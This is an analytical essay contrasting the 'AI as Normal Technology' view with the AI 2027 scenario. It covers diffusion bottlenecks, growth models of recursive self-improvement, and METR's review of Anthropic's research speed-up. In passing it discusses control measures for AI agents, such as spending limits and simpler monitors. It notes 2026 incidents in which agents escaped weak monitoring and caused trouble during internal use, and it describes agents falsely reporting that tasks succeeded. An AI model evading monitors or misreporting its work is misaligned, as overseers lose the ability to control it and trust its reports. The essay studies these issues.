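The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor describe current AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as one. They call the prediction their median outcome and give no probabilities. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and don't claim that progress will stop there. They decline to guess what comes next, arguing by analogy that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully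 have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into stages, and they think something slows progress at each one. Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gave examples:

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
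|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

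Diffusion consists of early adoption and adaptation. The AI Futures Project's rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes much of the evidence for these limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit on invention. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on the transformer for most of a decade, despite its known limitations. They also cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. A large increase in AI-assisted research might therefore produce less progress than its volume suggests. This limit is the least convincing of those they propose. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, a company can speed up a great deal without replacing the transformer, as one would expect from Clark's account of AI research.

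The next delay comes in turning a method into a useful product. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a simulated game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This process took over two decades, because they couldn't safely put vast numbers of unfinished cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in medicine and economic policy, where learning often requires experiments on people.

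Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of them relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is the failure of a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

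Adaptation is often the hardest stage because many people have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. In another example, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, developers might one day sit down with each client and generate software for that client's needs on the spot, instead of selling everyone the same program. This would change what business software is, and proponents of the normal-technology view expect the shift to take decades however fast AI improves.

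### How factories adapted to electricity

The gradualists' main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth.

Many factory owners who switched to electricity put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft, the belts and the building. They gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building and new ways of managing workers, and few owners wanted to abandon a factory that still worked.

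For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity's effect barely showed in productivity statistics, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s. According to economists cited in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year in the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, then growth doubled for ten years from 1915.

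Another cause of the delay was that the industries using a new technology are at first a small part of the economy, so even large gains in them hardly affect the total. The IMF (2025) gives this as a reason why steam power took so long to raise growth. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the improvement came only in the late 1990s.

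These cases are good evidence that the benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late. They are weaker evidence that AI will take as long as electricity did, since there are only a few cases and part of the delay came from how long buildings last. Electricity also eventually brought a burst of growth, so a long, slow start doesn't guarantee gradual change afterwards.

### Doing well on average

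Narayanan calls the main obstacle to turning models into products the capability-reliability gap, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it nearly every time. Benchmarks usually report an average score, but a customer may care much more about the worst case.

Suppose an AI agent must complete 50 steps in a row and any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its tasks. At 99.9% per step it finishes about 95%. An improvement of less than one percentage point turns a frustrating product into a useful one. (This assumes that the agent never notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that does can be reliable even if its individual steps are not.)

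A test may also fail to measure the job. AI can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan said in his talk, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He separates legal work such as translating, summarising and searching documents from the harder task of building an argument, where an invented precedent can ruin a case.

Narayanan uses radiology, the reading of medical scans, to warn forecasters. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Instead, official projections showed the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case a machine could match a person at each task and still not replace them. He doesn't think radiologists are protected by some identified skill that AI lacks.

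### Weak links

Even if AI were perfectly reliable, the parts of a job it couldn't speed up would limit how much faster the whole job got done. Economists call these slow parts weak links. Suppose AI makes 80% of a ten-hour job ten times faster. The eight hours it helps with shrink to 0.8, but the other two don't change, so the job now takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

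overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*].

For this job, the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. If AI did its part instantly, the 0.08 would drop to zero and the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or five times. Faster AI could not raise it further, because the two hours of other work would remain.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
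|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same idea to the economy in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth, and they think people who predict explosive growth often misidentify the bottleneck. For example, they doubt that a shortage of new findings is holding science back. Similarly, the Industrial Revolution needed complementary inventions and the right economic and political conditions as well as steam power.

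The table can support either side, though. If AI speeds up 80% of the work, making it infinitely fast instead of ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6x to 5x. Raising the share from 80% to 99% raises the ceiling from 5x to 100x. Gradualists expect the remaining work to include tasks, such as clinical trials and negotiations, that AI can't simply take over, while rationalists expect AI to learn most of it.

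The calculation also limits the size of the change but not its speed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 54 years to grow fivefold. If AI made every job five times faster within a decade, the weak-link argument would still hold, but the result would be revolutionary. Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion therefore also depends on slow diffusion.

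### Limiting what AI has the power to do

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for safety by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well an AI solves the problems people give it, while power is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit. But an AI's power also depends on which accounts, machines and decisions people let it control.

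This leaves two ways to prevent a loss of control. People can stop a very capable AI from gaining dangerous power, or try to make sure that a very powerful AI has good aims. Rationalists tend to concentrate on the second, alignment, because they are pessimistic about limiting AI's power, while Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about relying on alignment and concentrate on limiting power.

Narayanan and Kapoor would supervise AI with methods borrowed from computer security and from engineers who prevent accidents. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would soon approve everything without checking, or a competitor with a less careful system would win. Suppose a hospital uses AI to pay its bills. It could let the AI read invoices but not patient records, and stop all payments automatically if the daily total exceeded a limit. A simpler and more predictable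 program could check for unusual payments, and the hospital could hold the money for a day so that staff could reverse a mistake. None of these measures requires anybody to know the AI's true goals. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing part of human work.

They think such controls can work because AI won't be much more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much. They argue that in most other fields, trained people with good tools already perform close to the best possible level, and the remaining gap is due to unavoidable chance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

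The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the level of the best humans. Researchers identified unusually good forecasters only after the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying the subject in the 1980s, and better ways to combine forecasts followed. Before then, someone might have taken professional pundits for the upper limit. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this rebuttal to Alexander and reply that he has misread them. They don't think biology fixes human ability, and they expect people to improve too by using better AI. This is a reasonable answer as long as the human contributes something, but they admit that in chess the human can hardly do better than accept the machine's move.

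The two groups also disagree about what kind of opponent an AI would be. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Such measures work against common criminals but not against an opponent with far greater skill and resources. The project thinks early controls mainly provide time to solve alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. The incidents of summer 2026 make that look too optimistic, because OpenAI had strong reasons to monitor its agents well and failed to. Their claim might still be right if there were methods that would have worked had OpenAI used them properly, but they also predicted that businesses would have strong incentives to supervise their AI.

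### Why they prefer resilience to non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor take several kinds of AI risk seriously, including accidents, arms races and deliberate misuse. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is above zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using p(doom) in policy, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate it from.

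The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, is also hard to put a number on. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The Project also points to the early warnings about COVID, as Alexander did. Its argument is the stronger one. Research may one day show that the risk from AI is zero, but until then governments have to act without knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy allows for this to some extent, since it aims to reduce the uncertainty and prepare society for disasters in general.

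They call that preparation resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The main alternative is non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in a few trusted hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that non-proliferation suits nuclear weapons much better than AI. A bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download were then at most a few months behind the best.

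To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, a government would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the government's powers to grow with each new model and to outlast the original danger. They also think the policy could fail suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train AI. Dangerous abilities would then spread to a society that had relied on restricting them and neglected its other defences.

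Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is computer security. For years, programs that anyone can download have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Attackers use them, but so do defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws and have become better at distributing repairs. The transition was painful, and at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause another difficult period, and they want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find their weaknesses before attackers do.

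To prevent biological attacks, gradualists would concentrate on the steps after someone obtains information, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can test whether AI helps them get past these defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that non-proliferation has one practical advantage. A president can order a few companies to act, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They admit that the American government is bad at this. They also accept that limiting access to a new model may help briefly, if defenders use the delay. A scholar writing in the legal review Jotwell takes their argument to mean that laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature, but Narayanan and Kapoor support some rules now,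 such as transparency requirements for AI companies.

Their choice makes sense if people can survive disasters, recover and strengthen their defences. It makes much less sense to someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover. For that person, a few months' delay might be very valuable.

### Is AI too different from electricity?

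People could start using ChatGPT without first building a power station. The AI Futures Project argues that AI spreads unusually fast because it is cheap, general and enough like a person to fit into existing work, so a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal. It also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users. A hospital may spend years approving a prediction tool while its doctors consult a chatbot without asking permission.

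Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it and change how they work. The dispute is partly over what to count. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They accept that instant access has removed one delay, and that AI feels much faster than earlier technologies because people constantly have to decide whether to use it.

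A better version of the objection concerns AI workers rather than chatbots. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that learned like a new employee could study a firm's odd procedures, adapt to them, and perhaps help rewrite them. The AI Futures Project doubts that learning from experience must take AI decades. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades developers spent on self-driving cars may show only how inefficiently those systems learned.

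Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles have nothing to do with learning. However capable an AI is, it can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Earlier technologies have automated many of the easy parts of office work, so what remains often depends on regulation or on other people. These are good reasons to doubt that a better chatbot will transform a hospital, but weaker reasons to doubt that an AI as adaptable as the best human employee would. This is why the two sides care so much about whether such an AI is coming.

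They also disagree about where such an AI would come from. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, points out that the AIs in *AI 2027* become superintelligent in relative isolation in a laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt is possible. But AI companies can use their own models without persuading a hospital to adopt them or waiting for a regulator to approve them. According to the AI Futures Project, slow diffusion elsewhere would hardly matter at first, because the companies could use AI to build better AI, which they could then use to overcome other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no improvement in an AI's design will remove obstacles outside it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

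Competition could also speed up adoption. If one firm uses AI to halve its prices, its rivals may not have decades to reorganise. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition can also waste the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the court has more to read. They also expect companies that use unsafe AI to lose business. Competition probably matters most where customers can switch easily and mistakes are easy to fix, and matters less in courts and air traffic control.

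The most damaging objection to this case is that AI may be dangerous before it is widely adopted. Someone who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to retrain a workforce or redesign an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Thompson accepts their economic argument but doesn't share their confidence about safety, which is a consistent position.

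Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic caused trouble while their makers were testing them or using them internally. One can call internal use a kind of deployment, but then no slow stages of product development and adoption come between a new ability and the harm it does. This doesn't undermine their arguments for gradual economic change, but it makes their claim that society needn't worry much about the speed of development harder to defend.

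### The joint statement

In July 2025, people from both camps attended a two-day workshop at a Washington research centre, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a joint statement listing eleven points of agreement, which Asterisk published in November.

Both sides thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. An AI could do well on average and still sometimes get distracted, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. The AI Futures authors thought developers would probably fix such faults within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, and that humans would outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years.

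Both sides agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to automate most mental tasks in the long run, as machines did with most physical work. They think people would still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI and deciding what to use it for.

Both groups said that current AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and government staff who understand the technology. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

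By early 2026 AI had scored above 90% on two of the tests in Clark's comparison, which fits what both sides had said about benchmarks. But both had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes result shows that they were too cautious, unless one excludes mathematics from science or counts any human guidance as a failure of independence.

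### Why they see no midpoint

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to place the truth halfway between *AI 2027* and normal technology, because the two views differ on what causes society to change, not just on when it will. In *AI 2027*, sufficiently capable AI removes the obstacles in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of those obstacles lie outside the AI, so making it cleverer doesn't remove them. Someone who combines parts of both views may end up with contradictory predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

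This is why they refuse to describe 2035 or 2045. The AI Futures Project considers it a defect that they offer no scenario for the year the world will be transformed. They answer that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who think the technology determines the outcome. If people and institutions can choose between very different futures, there is no single future to describe. The lack of scenarios makes their view harder to test, although they have made some specific predictions, for example about forecasting and persuasion.

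Narayanan and Kapoor regard their position as the moderate one, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. But the name "AI as Normal Technology" has drawn objections. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how "normal" can describe a future in which company bosses leave most big decisions to AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts several of the points about benchmarks and slow diffusion but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, though it wouldn't have made clear what they were arguing against.

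They are right that averaging two dates is a poor way to combine two theories, but coherent positions do exist between the camps. They say themselves that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a person can accept one set and reject the other. For example, someone could expect hospitals to change slowly and still fear that an AI company might lose control of a system next year.

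### Their position in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They still expect AI advances to come quickly but be adopted slowly, and they think highly capable models will remain widely available.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticise some people on their own side of that argument, who they say correctly identify what slows AI down but then treat it as a reason to leave everything as it is. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. STABL will study how to remove bottlenecks that do no good and how to protect institutions that keep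 society stable. If it succeeds, AI should spread faster, so their forecast of slow change is partly a criticism of how institutions work now.

The biggest change is that they now pay more attention to recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they said they had barely discussed it because their argument didn't depend on it and they thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. It is now the first topic on STABL's research agenda. They say they study it because their model of progress differs from that of most people who forecast an intelligence explosion, and they want early warning if they are wrong.

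Their doubts centre on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks a computer can check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on the two kinds. When they first tested AI agents on writing research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

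## Is AI speeding up AI research?

The gradualists' best examples of slow change come from hospitals, courts and factories. American factories, for instance, took about half a century to reorganise around electricity. AI companies have adopted their own products much faster. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the company's new code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

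Short timelines depend heavily on how much AI that writes code and runs experiments has sped up AI research. If it leads to better AI sooner, and that AI speeds up research again, slow adoption in places like hospitals won't delay superintelligence by much. If it mostly produces more code, AI will keep improving at roughly the pace that people and chips allow, and the forecasts for 2027 lose their main support.

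### When does the feedback accelerate?

A simple growth model shows what the feedback has to overcome. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ,

where the growth rate is the percentage by which *A* improves each year. The number *a* measures the returns to effort. If it is 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the growth rate. The number *b* measures how much harder new ideas get to find. If it is 1, then each time software becomes twice as good, the same effort gives only half the growth rate.

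As long as people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much effort. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

Growth accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*a* − *b*), which is about 1.15 if *a* − *b* is 0.2 and about 0.87 if it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

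| *a* − *b* | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 0 | None | 10 years | 12 months |
| −0.2 | × 0.87 | 20 years | 3.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With *a* − *b* at 0.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, so the model must leave out something that eventually stops the process. But the first three doublings take 2.6 years at 0.2 and 3.5 years at −0.2, and noisy measurements would make the two cases hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improving AI would rarely look gradual, but in this model weak feedback looks gradual for years, whether the doublings are getting shorter or longer.

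### Chips and experiments

In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper with a fuller model in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The simple version leaves out computing power, but better software can't run more experiments than the chips allow.

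Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI supplies labour in proportion to *A* but the number of chips stays fixed, research effort grows only with the square root of *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power *a*/2 − *b*. An explosion now requires *a* to be more than twice *b*. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1, the exponent is 0.2 with unlimited chips, which produces an explosion, but −0.4 with fixed chips, so each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. If companies instead expand their stock of chips at a steady percentage rate, progress settles into steady growth.

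The square-root formula is also fairly generous, because it assumes extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. It partly can, since a good researcher gets more out of each experiment. But if testing an idea always takes a large training run lasting weeks, better planning can speed up research only to a limit set by the experiments, as in the weak-link argument.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but he thinks efficiency losses will prevent a runaway loop. Such a loop would need each generation of AI to produce a bigger improvement than the last, without losing efficiency along the way. He expects more waste and repetition as companies use more chips and agents on a problem, and he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

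AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text. Lambert says the best researchers instead make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, attracted enormous excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

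Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert also doubts that any company would let AI use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without people choosing the projects.

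In the growth model, this means *R* rises much more slowly than *A*. The most convincing part of Lambert's argument is the limit on how many agents are useful, as long as people have to assign the work. That limit would matter less if AI became good at choosing tasks for other AIs, though Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble before long. He also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step as companies used AI to polish every part of their work, so a burst of faster progress wouldn't refute him unless progress kept accelerating.

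### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has had the closest outside look at whether such a burst is under way. A small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time workers, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says it also had access to measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model, in a description quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

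*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Partway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer.

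The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that Anthropic never released because it dated them by when most employees got access. Data from public releases alone would omit these models, even though Anthropic was already using them to build their successors.

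| Comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5–2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse them | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The lower figure of 1.1 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team, but not all, accepted the estimate of about 2.

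METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, and the tests have few questions left that its models get wrong. All of these tests use well-specified tasks, so METR was unsure how well the results apply to messier work.

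The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that a sceptic looking only at public models could see one jump when Anthropic built Mythos and no other change in speed. The internal models make that hard to believe. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit them quite well. We can infer little about feedback from a one-off jump caused by training a bigger model, but a lasting change of slope could be the beginning of it.

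METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now they try far more. AI was still mainly helping people and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff described "signs of life".

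Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Lambert is right, such bottlenecks should be appearing. Readers can't check whether they are, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of them.

That was one of many cuts. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say where this affected its conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

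Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would help competitors, and a rationalist who wants AI to slow down shouldn't want everyone to have it. Still, the public part of the report supports "somewhere between slightly faster and three times as fast", while the narrower conclusion and nearly all of the case for crediting AI depend on trusting METR. METR has a good record and disclosed its conflicts of interest, so it deserves a fair amount of trust. It also wrote that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

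The same secrecy delayed earlier news. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

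### Was AI the cause?

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to something its competitors had already done. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the leading models' scores on the Epoch index had started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. Each company has had only one acceleration, and nobody attributed OpenAI's to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

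Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That explanation also fits METR's view that much of the progress in late 2025 came from things other than AI assistance. METR saw internal evidence that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but that is among the evidence that Anthropic removed. The public scores alone aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

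Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI-written code does not necessarily lead directly to faster progress. AI also wrote most of its production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Either a lot changed in a few weeks or the two statements refer to different things.

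OpenAI's evidence favours acceleration. On 22 November it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes its record of pretraining loss on its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown.

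This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Lambert warns that lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI, new ideas or more chips. But they make nostalgebraist's explanation less complete. Reasoning models come from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so a late start on reasoning wouldn't by itself make pretraining improve faster.

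Four days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

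### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at short, checkable tasks amounts to skill at research, and they helped run an experiment to test this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an AI agent the main question from a good unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

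They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from its training data. For each paper's research question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for chips, a computer and full web access.

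The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and checks, and submitting drafts to online reviewing tools. People stepped in only for a few practical matters, such as a bug in the agent software. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

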